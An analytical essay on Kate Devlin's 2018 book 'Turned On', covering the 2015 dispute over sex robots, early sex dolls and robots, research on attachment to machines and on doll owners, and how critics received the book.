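# Kate Devlin's "Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots" (2018): arguments, reception and predictions

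## The dispute over sex robots and the machines Devlin found, 2015 to 2018

Bloomsbury Sigma published *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots*, a popular science book by the computer scientist Kate Devlin, in October 2018. Devlin uses sex robots to ask how people form close ties with machines, and argues that machines for intimacy need not look human. The book followed a public quarrel in 2015 over whether anyone should build sex robots.

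Devlin took her first degree, in archaeology, at Queen's University Belfast. According to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin*, she then took a master's at Queen's and a doctorate at Bristol, both in computer science. She was teaching computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, when the dispute over sex robots began, and had moved to King's by the time the book came out. She told Hogan (2019), in an interview in *Sex and Robots*, that her interest began with a pub conversation about whether a robot could feel pain or emotion, which then turned to sex.

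The press used several terms loosely. A sex doll is a life-size figure for sexual use or companionship that has no software and cannot move on its own. A sex robot is a machine for sexual use that has a body and some ability to move, sense or converse. In 2018, most were dolls with an animated head and a chatbot. An AI companion is software with no body, usually a chatbot, that people use as a friend or partner. Sex tech is any technology for sex or intimacy, from toys to apps. It includes teledildonics, which are sex toys that someone can control over the internet. Humanoid means shaped like a human.

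### The campaign of September 2015

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist and robot ethicist at De Montfort University in Leicester, and Erik Billing, a robotics researcher at the University of Skövde in Sweden, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015. The BBC had reported the story by 15 September, when Siegel (2015) shared it with robotics readers in *Call for a ban on robots designed as sex toys*. The founders modelled their campaign on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Shortly before the launch, AI and robotics researchers had published an open letter against such weapons. Richardson recalls in *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?* that an Oxford academic who had signed that letter replied that he would not sign a similar one about sex robots.

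Richardson sets out the reasoning in *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, a short paper from the same month. She starts from David Levy, whose 2007 book *Love and Sex with Robots* opened the subject to academic study. Levy had drawn explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a sex robot. Richardson accepts the comparison and reasons that, if paid sex is the model, what matters is what happens in paid sex.

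She argues that prostitution has only one subject, the buyer, who attends to his own wants and treats the seller as a thing. She quotes men from a study of buyers, one of whom compared the transaction to "renting a girlfriend or wife". She also borrows the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's idea that empathy holds social life together, and argues that prostitution encourages the buyer to turn his empathy off. In her view, a designer who models a machine on this relationship reproduces its disregard for the other party.

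Richardson, an anthropologist, fears that sex robots will harm women, even if the robots themselves feel nothing. She argues that people attribute human thoughts and feelings to objects, and that designers put their ideas of gender, class and race into what they build. She told Vice's site Broadly that her worry was how the technology "reinforces and contributes to society's inequalities". The campaign similarly objects that sex robots would further objectify women (treat them as things for others' use) and reduce human empathy, and that both adult and child versions would reinforce inequality and violence. The legal scholar John Danaher copied out its list of objections on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015).

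Levy had also suggested that sex robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson disagrees, because buyers could already get vibrators, blow-up dolls and RealDolls, the silicone figures made by the Californian firm Abyss Creations, and she sees no corresponding fall in prostitution. She adds that the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000, as the internet grew. These figures are weak support for her view, since they are consistent with new technology increasing prostitution but also with prostitution growing more slowly than it would have without substitutes.

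Danaher, Earp and Sandberg, in *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, rebuilt the argument in four steps:

1. Paid sex is ethically problematic, chiefly because it objectifies the seller.
2. Makers are modelling relations with sex robots on paid sex, so the two will share its bad features.
3. Relations with sex robots will therefore be problematic too.
4. Therefore we ought to campaign against sex robots.

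They think the first step rests on a selective picture of sex work, and cite research in which only a minority of clients commit violence and regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. Even if the picture were right, they add, customers routinely ignore the feelings of massage therapists and carpenters, and nobody proposes to ban massage. They also question the move from the third step to the fourth, because a total ban needs far more justification than asking engineers to keep ethics in mind, and they could not work out which Richardson wanted. In a single news report she had apparently asked both for a ban and for only an examination of what such machines mean. The website Broadly reported that she and Billing did not want to ban sex dolls entirely and hoped to start a debate.

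There was some official support for a ban, at least in Malaysia, where government opposition stopped a conference on love and sex with robots that Levy was organising for that November. Danaher and his co-authors doubt that the campaign had much to do with it.

### Devlin's reply

Devlin first responded through the press office of her university, Goldsmiths, in *Campaign to ban sex robot research is "shortsighted"*. Her fuller response, *In defence of sex machines* (Devlin, 2015), appeared on 17 September in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers.

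Devlin concedes that society already has enough sexism and sexual objectification, and that men have designed sex robots for men. She shares Richardson's misgivings about Levy's use of sex work as a template and agrees that a discussion of gender and sex in robotics is overdue.

Devlin disputes the idea that sex robots must follow a fixed template. Richardson defines them as machines "in the form of women or children", which Devlin thinks leaves out most of what they could become. She calls a machine "a blank slate" and asks why it should be male or female at all. She suggests that sex robots might be used in therapy, and even in treating sex offenders, subject to ethical safeguards, because psychologists had already tried virtual reality in their field. She also warns against carrying "established prudishness" into new technology, arguing that silence about sex has caused a great deal of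 misery. She thinks a ban would end the conversation before it had started, and that the technology's infancy is "a reason to shape it, not ban it".

This bears on the second of the four steps. If designers can stop copying paid sex, the analogy weakens, and Danaher and his co-authors suspect that Richardson's opposition might soften if robots could support a more equal kind of relationship. If so, the two women disagreed less than the headlines suggested. But the blank slate is hard to reconcile with another sentence in Devlin's article, where she grants that people bring their prejudices and assumptions to these machines. Richardson makes the same point, and Devlin does not explain how designers can leave the prejudices behind. Devlin also argues mostly against an outright ban, which Richardson may not have been asking for.

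She was blunter with Broadly, saying that the campaign "reeks of moral panic" and presumes that women would not want sex robots for their own pleasure. She also asked why a sex robot should look human, a question she later pursued at two hackathons and then in the book.

### The book and its history of artificial lovers

In November 2017 Devlin told Wilton, in *Beyond sex robots*, that she was writing *Turned On: The Science of the Sex Robot* and was behind schedule. Prospect magazine's author page, *Kate Devlin*, still used that title in 2018, and the Wellcome Collection's library lists the book under a third subtitle, *The science and psychology of sex robots* (2018). The book came out in Britain on 18 October 2018, according to King's College London's *Senior lecturer Kate Devlin publishes new book Turned On* (2018), and in the United States on 18 December, according to New York Journal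 of Books' *Turned On*. A British paperback, *Turned On* (2020), followed on 20 February 2020. Devlin's *Turned On* has 288 pages in hardback and ten chapters between an introduction and an epilogue, with titles like "Silicone Valleys" and "Law and Disorders".

Much of the book's first half is history. Bill Capossere gives the most detailed account of it in his Fantasy Literature review of *Turned On*, and admits he had not expected a tour of classical literature. The history includes Laodamia, who in Greek myth commissions a bronze likeness of her dead husband and takes it to bed. In Gizmodo's version, a servant sees her embracing the statue and mistakes it for a lover. Her father bursts in, finds the bronze and burns it on a pyre, hoping to end her torment, and Laodamia throws herself onto the fire. Greek and Latin writers left about a dozen stories of people in love with statues.

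Devlin also cites Nabis, who ruled Sparta around 200 BC and had a lifelike machine in the image of his wife, Apega. This example fits a history of humanoid machines better than a history of lovers, because the Greek historian Polybius, who tells the story, describes the machine as a tool for extortion. When a man refused to give Nabis money, it took him in its arms and pressed him against nails under its clothes.

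Devlin then turns to sex toys. Capossere mentions ancient phalluses that may have had a sexual as well as a ritual use, and the Greek *olisbokollix*, a breadstick baked hard for sexual use. King's College London's *Do you need some body to love?* dates the start of Devlin's survey to 28,000 years ago. For the modern sex-tech industry, Capossere reports her figure of 30 billion dollars, excluding online porn. A 2017 article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *World’s first sex robot* (2017) gives the same total but includes virtual-reality porn and apps for finding sexual partners, and neither figure measures demand for robots.

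Devlin rejects the vibrator's famous origin story, in which Victorian doctors used it to bring women to orgasm as a treatment for hysteria. Rachel Maines made the case for the story in *The Technology of Orgasm*, and it spread to popular books, a Broadway play and a feature film. Hallie Lieberman and Eric Schatzberg checked Maines's sources for *A failure of academic quality control* (2018) and found no evidence in them that doctors had done this. In *Sextech Salon With Kate Devlin* (2018), on the blog of the sex-toy maker MysteryVibe, Devlin called the story a myth with "little to no evidence" behind it and recommended Lieberman's book *Buzz*. She probably takes the same view in *Turned On*, since Big Issue North's *Data dating* (2018) quotes a pun from the book that everything readers think they know about vibrators is "a phallusy".

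Devlin turns from toys to automata, the self-moving figures of ancient Greece and China and their later European descendants. Capossere's summary places a life-size flute player with a repertoire of twelve songs in the seventeenth century, but Jacques de Vaucanson showed that machine in Paris in 1738. The error may be Capossere's or the book's. The Mechanical Turk, which Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in 1770, seemed to play chess by itself but had a man inside. Devlin notes that the full workings of the hoax did not become public for nearly a hundred years. She then moves from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws and machine learning.

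Devlin turns to history partly out of an archaeologist's habit. She told Hogan that the archaeological record shows how societies reacted to new technology, from fire to the plough, and she looks at robots in the same way. Seen like this, the tabloid alarm looks like another case of people being frightened by a new device. The history also lets her separate the wish for an artificial lover from the machines themselves. In a New Humanist podcast recorded during the pandemic, she said that stories of the perfect artificial lover go back to ancient Greece, while attempts to build one are only a few years old.

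The history supports both sides of Devlin's dispute with Richardson. Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue Devlin had mentioned in her 2015 article, gets a woman of his own design, which is very close to what the campaign objects to. Laodamia helps Devlin more, because she is a woman who wants one particular man back.

### Roxxxy, Samantha and Harmony

The only existing sex robot that Richardson named in her 2015 paper was Roxxxy, from the New Jersey company TrueCompanion. Its maker, Douglas Hines, had unveiled it in Las Vegas on 9 January 2010. According to *Lovotics* (Cheok, Karunanayaka and Zhang, 2017), when someone touched its hand there, it said that it liked holding hands. *Lovotics* points out that this needed only a sensor linked to a recording and did not demonstrate conversation. Hines's website began taking orders in February 2010 at $6,495. He said he had about 4,000 pre-orders,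 but a 2012 Wikipedia entry quoted in *Lovotics* records that no actual customer had ever surfaced. *Lovotics* still calls the launch a milestone, mostly because of the public interest it created. More than five years later, *Should we ban sex robots?* (Speed, 2015) covered the launch of Roxxxy as that week's news.

Samantha was a system of sensors and software that the Barcelona engineer Sergi Santos, working with his wife Maritsa Kissamitaki, fitted to existing sex dolls. According to The Irish Times' *Robot love*, it registered touch and voiced approval when someone triggered the right sensors. Devlin told the paper that Santos had good intentions but that she was "not convinced he was going the right way about it". Samantha became famous mostly because of a festival in Austria in 2017. UnHerd's *Do androids dream of electric sheets* (2019) recounts widespread reports that visitors had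 molested the doll, and Santos's complaint that they had behaved "like barbarians".

Harmony was the most advanced of the three. Devlin saw it at Abyss Creations in San Marcos, California, where the chief executive, Matt McMullen, demonstrated it. AI and Faith's *Turned On* quotes her description at length. McMullen flips a switch, and the head lifts and the eyes open, while the body "remains motionless: it contains no moving parts". He asks a question into an iPad and Harmony answers in a soft Scottish accent, its mouth moving with the words. The head could also turn, blink and smile. The body was an ordinary RealDoll, made of silicone over steel joints that an owner could pose, and it could not stand unaided.

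The iPad app produced the conversation. Owners used it to choose a personality, such as flirtatious, loving or jokey, and could also run it without a doll, as a chatbot with a customisable on-screen figure. According to Hogan, Devlin gave the app's price as $20 in 2019. The app came before the large language models behind today's chatbots, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent language. The hardware cost far more. In 2017 the company announced a price of $15,000 and a sale date at the end of that year. When The Irish Times interviewed Devlin about her new book, Abyss was still preparing to ship it, at $8,000 to $10,000 for the head and $6,000 or more for the body.

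Wilton had asked Devlin which myths about sex robots needed debunking, and she had answered, "That they exist." She said the existing machines were mechanised sex dolls with some chatbot software. Harmony does count as a sex robot under the broad definition at the start of this section, so Devlin's point depends on what people expect a sex robot to be. Newspaper readers were picturing the androids of *Westworld*, and Harmony was clearly not one of those. Devlin's own publisher, however, wrote in the blurb for *Turned On* (2018) that sex robots are "here, and here to stay".

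The Robot Report, a trade publication, shared Devlin's view and thought "semi-mechanical dolls" was a better name for most of what companies were selling as sex robots. Devlin told Hogan that a "sex robot" brothel the media reported in Houston actually had dolls that moaned a bit. She also saw little money behind actual sex robots. Three or four places in the world were working on a moving humanoid for sex, none with corporate backing, and Abyss had fifteen people on its factory floor.

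## What the book argues about attachment, human form, gender and harm

The robots Devlin found could do very little, so most of her argument is about the people who use them.

### Attachment and the robot seal

In the late 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at MIT, noticed that people who interacted with robots formed an emotional relationship with them, "much like the relationship with a pet". Devlin cites this observation. Her explanation, which AI and Faith quotes, is that people treat a responsive thing as if it understood them, even when they know it does not, because that is how they treat each other and animals.

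Devlin also cites Julie Carpenter, who studied American military teams working with bomb-disposal robots. Devlin told Big Issue North that some operators felt angry and sad when a robot was destroyed, and some held funerals. In Hidden Brain's *Sex Machines*, she said the bond formed partly because the robots kept people alive. That is a different cause from responsiveness, since a bomb-disposal robot does nothing to seem friendly.

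Paro, a therapeutic robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, fits her explanation better. It has microphones and touch sensors under its fur, closes its eyes and squeals when someone strokes it, and can learn names. Devlin writes that in one study, care-home residents interacted more with Paro than with the home's dog, and more with each other when Paro was present.

Her description matches *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* (2013), a randomised trial with forty residents of a care home in Auckland, New Zealand. One group had hour-long sessions with Paro twice a week for twelve weeks, while the other went to the home's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other. Residents talked to and touched the robot more than the dog, and more of them joined conversations about the robot than about the dog.

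The comparison with the dog favours Paro, though, because the researchers observed residents with the seal in sessions devoted to it, but with the dog during general activities, when it happened to be around. The residents also already knew the dog. The trial gives good reason to think Paro gets people talking, but not that they would choose it over a live animal.

A much larger Australian trial comes closer to testing Devlin's point about responsiveness. Gizmodo reports that researchers recruited 415 people with dementia from 28 care facilities in Queensland. For ten weeks, some had a working Paro, some had a Paro with its robotic features disabled, and the rest had their usual care. Residents with the working seal engaged with it more, verbally and visually, than residents with the disabled one did. Since the two seals looked the same, the difference probably came from the movement and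 sound.

It is less clear whether Paro benefits people. A 2019 systematic review, *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, found a modest reduction in agitation across two pooled trials (a standardised difference of 0.32) but no effect on depression across four. A presentation from Human-Animal Interaction (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and the research as lacking rigour, and lists infantilisation among the concerns.

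Devlin herself raises the concern about deception. She asks of users with dementia, "Is Paro tricking them?" and wonders whether it is enough that they engage and seem to benefit. She was firmer in a later interview with New Humanist, saying that robots are becoming a new social category, that people know all along they are dealing with technology, and that "there's no deception going on".

This answer works well for soldiers and doll owners but poorly for people with dementia, who prompted the objection, because some of them may not be able to tell that the seal is a machine. The case for giving them Paro therefore has to rest on its benefits, which are modest.

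Devlin also argues that bonds with robots will not replace human ones. In *Will Sex Robots Cure The 'Incel' Phenomenon?*, she told Interview Magazine that a robot companion would offer "some other form of relationship". She says care homes can have robots as well as human contact, and that there are too few human carers anyway. But that shortage would also tempt managers to use robots instead of people, however distinct the two bonds feel to residents. Devlin notes that people in surveys accept robots for the elderly but not for their own children, and thinks this reveals something about how society treats old people.

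### Machines that feel nothing

Devlin thinks people can become attached to a machine that understands nothing, and she is clear that the machines of 2018 understood nothing. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached championship level at the board game Go in 2017 after playing against itself for three days. In its summary, AI and Faith says the same program taught itself chess in four hours, but that was its successor, AlphaZero.

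Devlin describes deep learning as pattern recognition. A computer can pick out the cat in a photograph because it has worked out visual rules for sorting images, without knowing what a cat is. This was a common way to explain the image classifiers of the time. Devlin told Big Issue North that she was on the fence about whether machines could ever be conscious, and that people might fail to recognise a machine's consciousness if it arose. She pointed out to Interview Magazine that people had failed for centuries to recognise sentience in animals.

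AI and Faith's reviewer takes the book to mean that Samantha, the operating system a man falls in love with in the film *Her*, is pure fantasy, but Devlin called the film "perfectly feasible" in Big Issue North. The reviewer was thinking of Samantha's mind, and Devlin of the man's attachment. Devlin said that someone could already tell all their secrets to an online correspondent without knowing it was a bot. That example is hard to reconcile with her claim that no deception is involved.

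Devlin told New Humanist that love between humans is often one-sided too, since plenty of people love someone who does not know they exist. People also grow fond of robot vacuum cleaners, and they might feel a rapport with a machine that only seems to respond to their moods.

Unrequited love is an imperfect parallel for attachment to a robot, because the other person is not pretending to return the love, whereas Harmony's software produced lines like "10 minutes without you seems like an eternity". Shankar Vedantam, who hosts Hidden Brain, asked Devlin whether a lover with no needs of its own is good for anyone. She replied that designers could build needs in, that she was in no position to judge people who liked the arrangement, and that humans are "pretty good at moderating what they do". Her account of one-sided love explains why people get attached to robots but does not settle whether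 they should.

### The case against the human shape

If people can bond with a robot seal or a bomb-disposal robot, a machine for intimacy need not look like a woman. Devlin also gives practical reasons for abandoning the human shape. A walking humanoid needs a lot of power from light batteries, and its owner needs somewhere to store it. "Are you going to have a secret cupboard?" she asked in an interview with Barker in *Sex, Robots and Touch*.

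She also appeals to the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that figures that look almost human cause unease. But she told Interview Magazine that the effect might vary between cultures and that children who grow up with robots might notice it less. It evidently doesn't bother people who spend thousands of dollars on a lifelike doll, either.

Her other objection is that these machines imitate what she described to This Is Hell! as a "very reductive stereotype of a woman". She expected the dolls to annoy her when she visited the RealDoll factory, but in a passage that Capossere quotes from the book she admits that "all I see is artistry and expertise. I'm conflicted." She still thought designers could do better.

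Near the end of the book, Devlin suggests a possible design: "A velvet or silk body, sensors and mixed genitalia, tentacles instead of arms?" In interviews she often described a sleeping bag that hugs the person inside it and perhaps vibrates. Its smart fabric would measure heart rate, sweat, skin responses and muscle movement and pass the readings to a program, which would adjust what the bag did. She told Interview Magazine that the technology already existed. In Dazed, the bag became a "sex duvet" that could also use data from health trackers.

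The book also describes a workshop where Devlin played a drawing game. The players invented sexual companions on folded paper, each adding a body part without seeing the rest. They drew wings, tentacles, squidgy bodies and a head that was a screen for reading erotica.

Devlin had already tried to get people to build such things. The first of her two hackathons, weekend events for building prototypes, took place at Goldsmiths on 17 and 18 December 2016. About fifty people produced fourteen projects, according to Prospect's *Intimacy rebooted*. They included vibrators that users controlled by moving their hands in the air, as with a theremin, and clothes for signalling consent. Some participants still worked with the human body. Ferreira (2016), in *At the first Sex Tech Hack, a hackathon on sexuality in London*, found one team, whose members had met a few hours earlier, scanning images from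 porn films.

Bela's *LovePad*, built by Caroline Yan Zheng, Jack Armitage, Patricia Alessandrini and Francisco Bernardo, won best in show. Its hand-sized controller, modelled on a breast, moved a soft silicone robot. *LovePad* seems to be the device Devlin described to New Humanist, in which squeezing the controller blew air into tentacles and made them curl around whatever body part they were on. Someone else could hold the controller, and the design suited any sex.

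Devlin told Wilton that the themes of the second hackathon, in November 2017, were intimacy, accessibility and personalisation. The title of Makery's *At Sex Tech Hack, the more you moan, the more it vibrates* (2017) appears to describe one project.

Devlin's favourites from the two events included a shawl with devices next to the skin, which people wore while watching a virtual scene. When rose petals fell in the scene, the wearer felt them land. Another team made inflatable tubes that squeezed the wearer like a hug, an idea similar to Devlin's sleeping bag.

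Such devices would be hard to sell. Devlin told New Humanist that many venture capitalists avoid anything with adult content. She also recalled that the Consumer Electronics Show gave a robotic vibrator an innovation award and then barred its maker from exhibiting, though the show had allowed a sex robot on stage.

They might not suit the people most likely to buy a sex robot either. *Beyond the Sex Doll* (Langcaster-James and Bentley, 2018) surveyed 83 members of online doll forums, most of whom owned at least one doll. When asked what attracted them to their dolls, 76 per cent chose realism, 44 per cent companionship and 24 per cent sexual performance. Only four people chose a lack of realism. Owners watched television with their dolls, wrote them love letters and imagined their side of conversations, and one wanted a doll that could "grip back when I hold her hand".

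A sleeping bag can squeeze someone, but it is hard to imagine telling it about your day. Devlin partly recognized this when she told Hidden Brain that a human form might add "the extra dimension of the reality of a relationship", which a sex toy lacks. *Guys and Dolls* (2020), her later study with Chloé Locatelli of Harmony's makers and potential customers, also found that they put companionship first.

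Her best reply is that doll owners are the wrong people to ask, because they have already chosen a human figure. She had other users in mind, such as couples living apart, disabled people and nursing-home residents who get no help meeting their sexual wishes. She also suggested to Barker that an AI with no body could provide conversation. The device would then provide touch while the software provided company, so neither would have to look human. Nobody at the hackathons seems to have tested whether people find this combination satisfying, and the prototypes show only that such a device can provide touch.

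### Gender, and what doll owners can tell us

In the book, Devlin calls herself a "pro-sex feminist with radical leanings". She told Barker that she took "pro-sex" from the American sex educator Betty Dodson. In this view, sex can simply be another form of interaction, one that empowers women, and need not be sacred or spiritual. Devlin complains that universities are happy to study sex to improve people's health but reluctant to study it to improve their pleasure.

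Devlin holds this feminist position and still agrees with Richardson that the current designs objectify women. But she told Big Issue North that no evidence supported a ban, and that there was "no evidence of harm" within the doll community.

Devlin's evidence came mostly from conversations with doll owners. They gave their dolls names and backstories, dressed them, photographed them and treated them with care, partly because the dolls were expensive. She told New Humanist that she had seen no evidence of dolls serving as an outlet for male violence. She also drew a parallel with pornography, which had become far more available without a matching rise in sexual violence. Richardson had used the same kind of evidence about prostitution and the internet, and it has the same weakness here, because other things changed over the same years.

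Interviews like these can show that some doll owners are gentle and sociable, which was worth knowing when newspapers portrayed them all as recluses. But they cannot establish how common such owners are, because a man who mistreats his doll is unlikely to volunteer for an interview. To find out whether owning a doll changes how a man treats women, researchers would have to follow owners over time and compare them with similar men who have no doll.

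There was little better evidence when Devlin was writing. Two years later, the review *Sex Doll Ownership* still found an "almost complete absence" of research into how dolls and robots affect their owners' attitudes and behaviour.

Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022) made the first systematic comparison in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, surveying 158 men who owned adult-like dolls and 135 who owned none. Each man read scenarios of rape, sexual assault and harassment, imagined himself as the perpetrator, and rated from 1 to 7 how aroused he would be, how much he would enjoy it and whether he would do the same. Owners averaged 1.74 and non-owners 1.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

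Owners scored lower, as the paper's abstract reports, only in a statistical model that holds nineteen other measures constant, including attitudes on which the groups differed. Without these controls, owners were more likely to see women as sex objects, to feel entitled to sex and to regard women as "unknowable". The "unknowable" scale includes the statement that most women cannot be trusted. The differences between the groups were small, at a quarter of a point or less on five-point scales, and answers to the entitlement questions were not consistent enough with one another to form a reliable measure.

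The survey also relied on the men's descriptions of themselves. It was advertised to owners as a study of whether society's beliefs about them were accurate, which gave them a reason to look harmless. Because it was taken at a single point in time, it cannot distinguish any effect of owning a doll from traits the men already had when they bought one.

Devlin told Hidden Brain that "very few" owners were driven by sex, but the same survey counts against that impression too. Harper and colleagues asked owners to rate their motives out of ten, and sexual gratification averaged 7.6, compared with 5.3 for companionship.

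Companionship may also be less reassuring than Devlin assumed. Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss surveyed 217 doll owners and found more hostility towards women among those who treated the doll as a partner than among those who used it as a sex toy. Desbuleux cautioned in PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be* that the link might not be causal. Some forum members whom Langcaster-James and Bentley surveyed were openly contemptuous of women, including one who wrote, "In real life women have fewer redeeming qualities."

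Devlin's narrow claim is so far consistent with these surveys, which have not found doll owners to be more inclined to sexual violence. She also took comfort from how well owners treat their dolls, but a man can be tender with a doll because he has given up on women.

Richardson thinks that looking for later violence misses much of the harm. *Man-Made Women* (Richardson and Odlind, 2022) cites Devlin's book among academic works it describes as largely favouring sex robots and crediting them with therapeutic value. Richardson and Odlind argue that sex is a mutual act between human beings, so nobody can have it with an object, and that these machines are pornographic representations whose existence dehumanises women. The campaign had accordingly renamed itself the Campaign Against Porn Robots in 2021.

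If the harm lies in the representation, a survey showing that owners are peaceful does not answer the objection. Devlin answers it by arguing for abandoning the humanoid form, which would remove the representation, so it is odd to list her simply as a defender of the machines. Devlin and those who raise the objection still disagree about what to do with the dolls people already own, and about whether a private fantasy that leads to no assault wrongs anyone.

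### Infidelity, consent and childlike dolls

In the introduction, Devlin asks whether sex with a robot counts as cheating, one of several opening questions that AI and Faith found largely unanswered. The question is practical for some owners, since nearly a quarter of the people in Langcaster-James and Bentley's survey were married or in a domestic partnership.

On consent, Devlin is sceptical of reports that festival visitors molested the doll Samantha. She told Barker that a man in one of her audiences said he had been there and that people were poking and pulling at the doll to see what it was made of. She thinks people can distinguish what is acceptable with a machine from what is acceptable with a person. She was more concerned about forums for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Some posters wanted a robot woman because they could control it completely,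 and she told Interview Magazine that nobody could "engineer out misogyny". A doll that looks like a real person raises a separate problem because that person can object. Devlin called making one without permission "definitely dodgy territory".

Devlin told Hidden Brain that childlike dolls were among the hardest parts of the book to write about. Some people argue that such a doll or robot would keep a man from offending against children, and others argue that it would make him more likely to offend. Devlin said there was no evidence either way and that an ethical study would probably never happen. She still told Big Issue North that this was the area that needed regulation. Importing such dolls into Britain was already illegal, and courts had heard cases against people who tried.

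Researchers have since run surveys, though not experiments. In *Exploring the ownership of child-like sex dolls*, Harper and Lievesley compared owners and non-owners among people attracted to children. Owners reported less arousal at hypothetical abuse scenarios, but also more sexually objectifying behaviour and a greater expectation of enjoying sexual contact with a child. These results can be read as supporting either theory, and asking people what they think they would do cannot rule out either one.

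## Reviews and press coverage, 2018 to 2020

The book's first reviewers wrote more about Devlin's style, structure and politics than about her evidence. Most of the research on doll owners had not yet been published.

### Tone and intended readers

Most reviewers found the book funny. In the science magazine Undark, Mark Wolverton quoted Devlin's complaint that people expected robot servants and got "a small, disc-shaped unit that beaches itself on the edges of rugs". Kirkus Reviews praised her "clever wit" and quoted her remark about voice assistants, "If it exists, people will try to corrupt it." The pop-culture site AIPT gave the book eight out of ten, but its reviewer thought some of the asides were too casual and would have trimmed them.

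The jokes that reviewers quote are about gadgets, the press and Devlin herself, not doll owners. The Times's reviewer, quoted by the bookseller Blue Cypress Books, thought one of Devlin's achievements was that readers are "invited not to laugh at them, but to understand them". That seems fair, given her admiration for the work at the RealDoll factory.

Wolverton also praised Devlin's "excellent nuts-and-bolts technical explanations" of machine learning, neural networks and language processing. Hilary Lamb was less impressed in Engineering & Technology, a magazine for engineers. In an extract on Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, she called the opening chapters an effective introduction for newcomers but "well-worn territory" for anyone who already follows robots and science fiction. Simon Cocking of Irish Tech News thought the book well suited to a general reader.

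Christopher M. Doran, in New York Journal of Books, called the text "rigorously scientific", at least as far as anyone had researched the topic. The qualification matters because Devlin had little evidence to draw on. Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020), in *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, searched five databases in August 2019 and found 98 academic publications on sex robots. Only twelve were empirical studies of use and effects, and none studied anyone who had used a sex robot. Eight were small online surveys of whether people would accept or try one.

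### Does the book wander?

The Times's reviewer also complained that the breadth of the book's ambition "can leave Turned On feeling a bit shapeless" and that it is sometimes unclear where Devlin is leading the reader. These criticisms appear in the longer passage on Book Marks but not in the bookseller's extract.

Readers who received advance copies through NetGalley were blunter. One, a third of the way through, thought Devlin had forgotten her subject "in her fervor to provide historical perspective". Another described the chapters on ancient statues, consciousness and the foundations of AI as "intellectual foreplay". A third reader said they had learned more about the current state of sex robots from an hour of late-night cable television than from the book.

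Reviewers disagreed about which part of the book lacked focus. Lamb preferred the second half. Capossere enjoyed the history, thought the book dragged a little in the middle, and welcomed the turn to ethics. AIPT's reviewer liked both the history and the philosophy but was disappointed that the final chapters spend so long on sex toys and other devices that are not robots.

The complaint about the history is partly fair. Devlin does not reach the RealDoll factory until about halfway through the book, and before then she tells stories only loosely connected to robots, such as the invention of corn flakes as part of a bland diet meant to discourage masturbation.

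AIPT's complaint is weaker, because the later chapters contain the book's main proposal, that machines for intimacy need not look human. Internet-connected toys were also products people could buy in 2018, and they had problems that a silicone doll does not. One NetGalley reader, a graduate student in cybersecurity, was alarmed by Devlin's account of an intruder obtaining data that toys had stored under their users' identities. Still, readers of a book with "Robots" in the subtitle could reasonably have expected more about them at the end.

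Cocking similarly criticized the book as at times "a wide and comprehensive screen grab" of current trends. It does survey more than it argues. Devlin has an original idea about design, but she introduces it late, so readers who stop during the discussion of automata will miss it.

### The questions in the introduction

AI and Faith's reviewer objected that Devlin leaves unanswered most of the provocative questions she opens with, such as whether engineers could build desire into a machine and whether sex robots will lead to violence or destroy human relationships. The reviewer found her so even-handed that some readers might decide the topic was "just plain . . . boring". Cocking, too, finished the book still wondering whether sex with a robot counts as infidelity.

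Capossere also found that the book had more questions than answers, but he thought this "made perfect sense" because society had barely reached the "pre-phase" of sex robots. He believed good non-fiction should leave readers to think.

His defence works for questions about the effects of sex robots. Nobody could have known in 2018 whether the robots make their users violent, because there were hardly any users, so Devlin was right not to make strong predictions. Döring and colleagues found many authors who did, some expecting greater happiness for everyone and others dehumanisation and isolation.

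It works less well for the question about cheating, because a writer can take a view on what partners owe each other without data on robot owners. There was also a little research to draw on. In 2018, Szczuka and Krämer published an experiment on how heterosexual women react to imagining their partner with a robot rather than with another woman.

Devlin did answer some of the questions when Mark Hogan pressed her in Hot Press (2019), putting two of them to her almost word for word. Asked whether sexually active robots had a role in healthcare, she said "Yeah!", though "not necessarily robots, but certainly sex technology". Asked whether society would accept this, she said "No!" and explained that people find it hard to talk about sex and old age, and that care homes take away residents' opportunities for intimacy. But when Hogan asked whether sex robots would relieve loneliness and misogyny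 or make them worse, she said that there was no evidence and she had not decided. So at least some of the book's even-handedness reflects real uncertainty.

Several reviewers nevertheless thought Devlin had reached a clear conclusion. The Times's reviewer took her to conclude that society has nothing to fear from the sex robot, and AI and Faith's reviewer that there was nothing to get "overly alarmed about". If they read her correctly, that conclusion deserves criticism more than the questions she leaves open, because she can't justify calling sex robots harmless while saying that nobody knows their effects.

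### The charge of polemic

Wolverton liked the book but thought that Devlin slipped at times into "somewhat heavy-handed feminist polemics", a tendency he says she admits to. His examples are her view that the *Blade Runner* films have "a woman problem" and her explanation of why most sex robots look like idealised women. He thinks the reason may not be "solely" male objectification.

A reader who had finished the book replied in the comments that it gave background and opposing views, and that feminism "isn't tangential or polemic in this context, it is central". Another comment accused Wolverton of implying that a woman could not be objective about the subject. He suggested that the intimacy of the topic made arguments about it more personal, but he did not write that women could not be objective.

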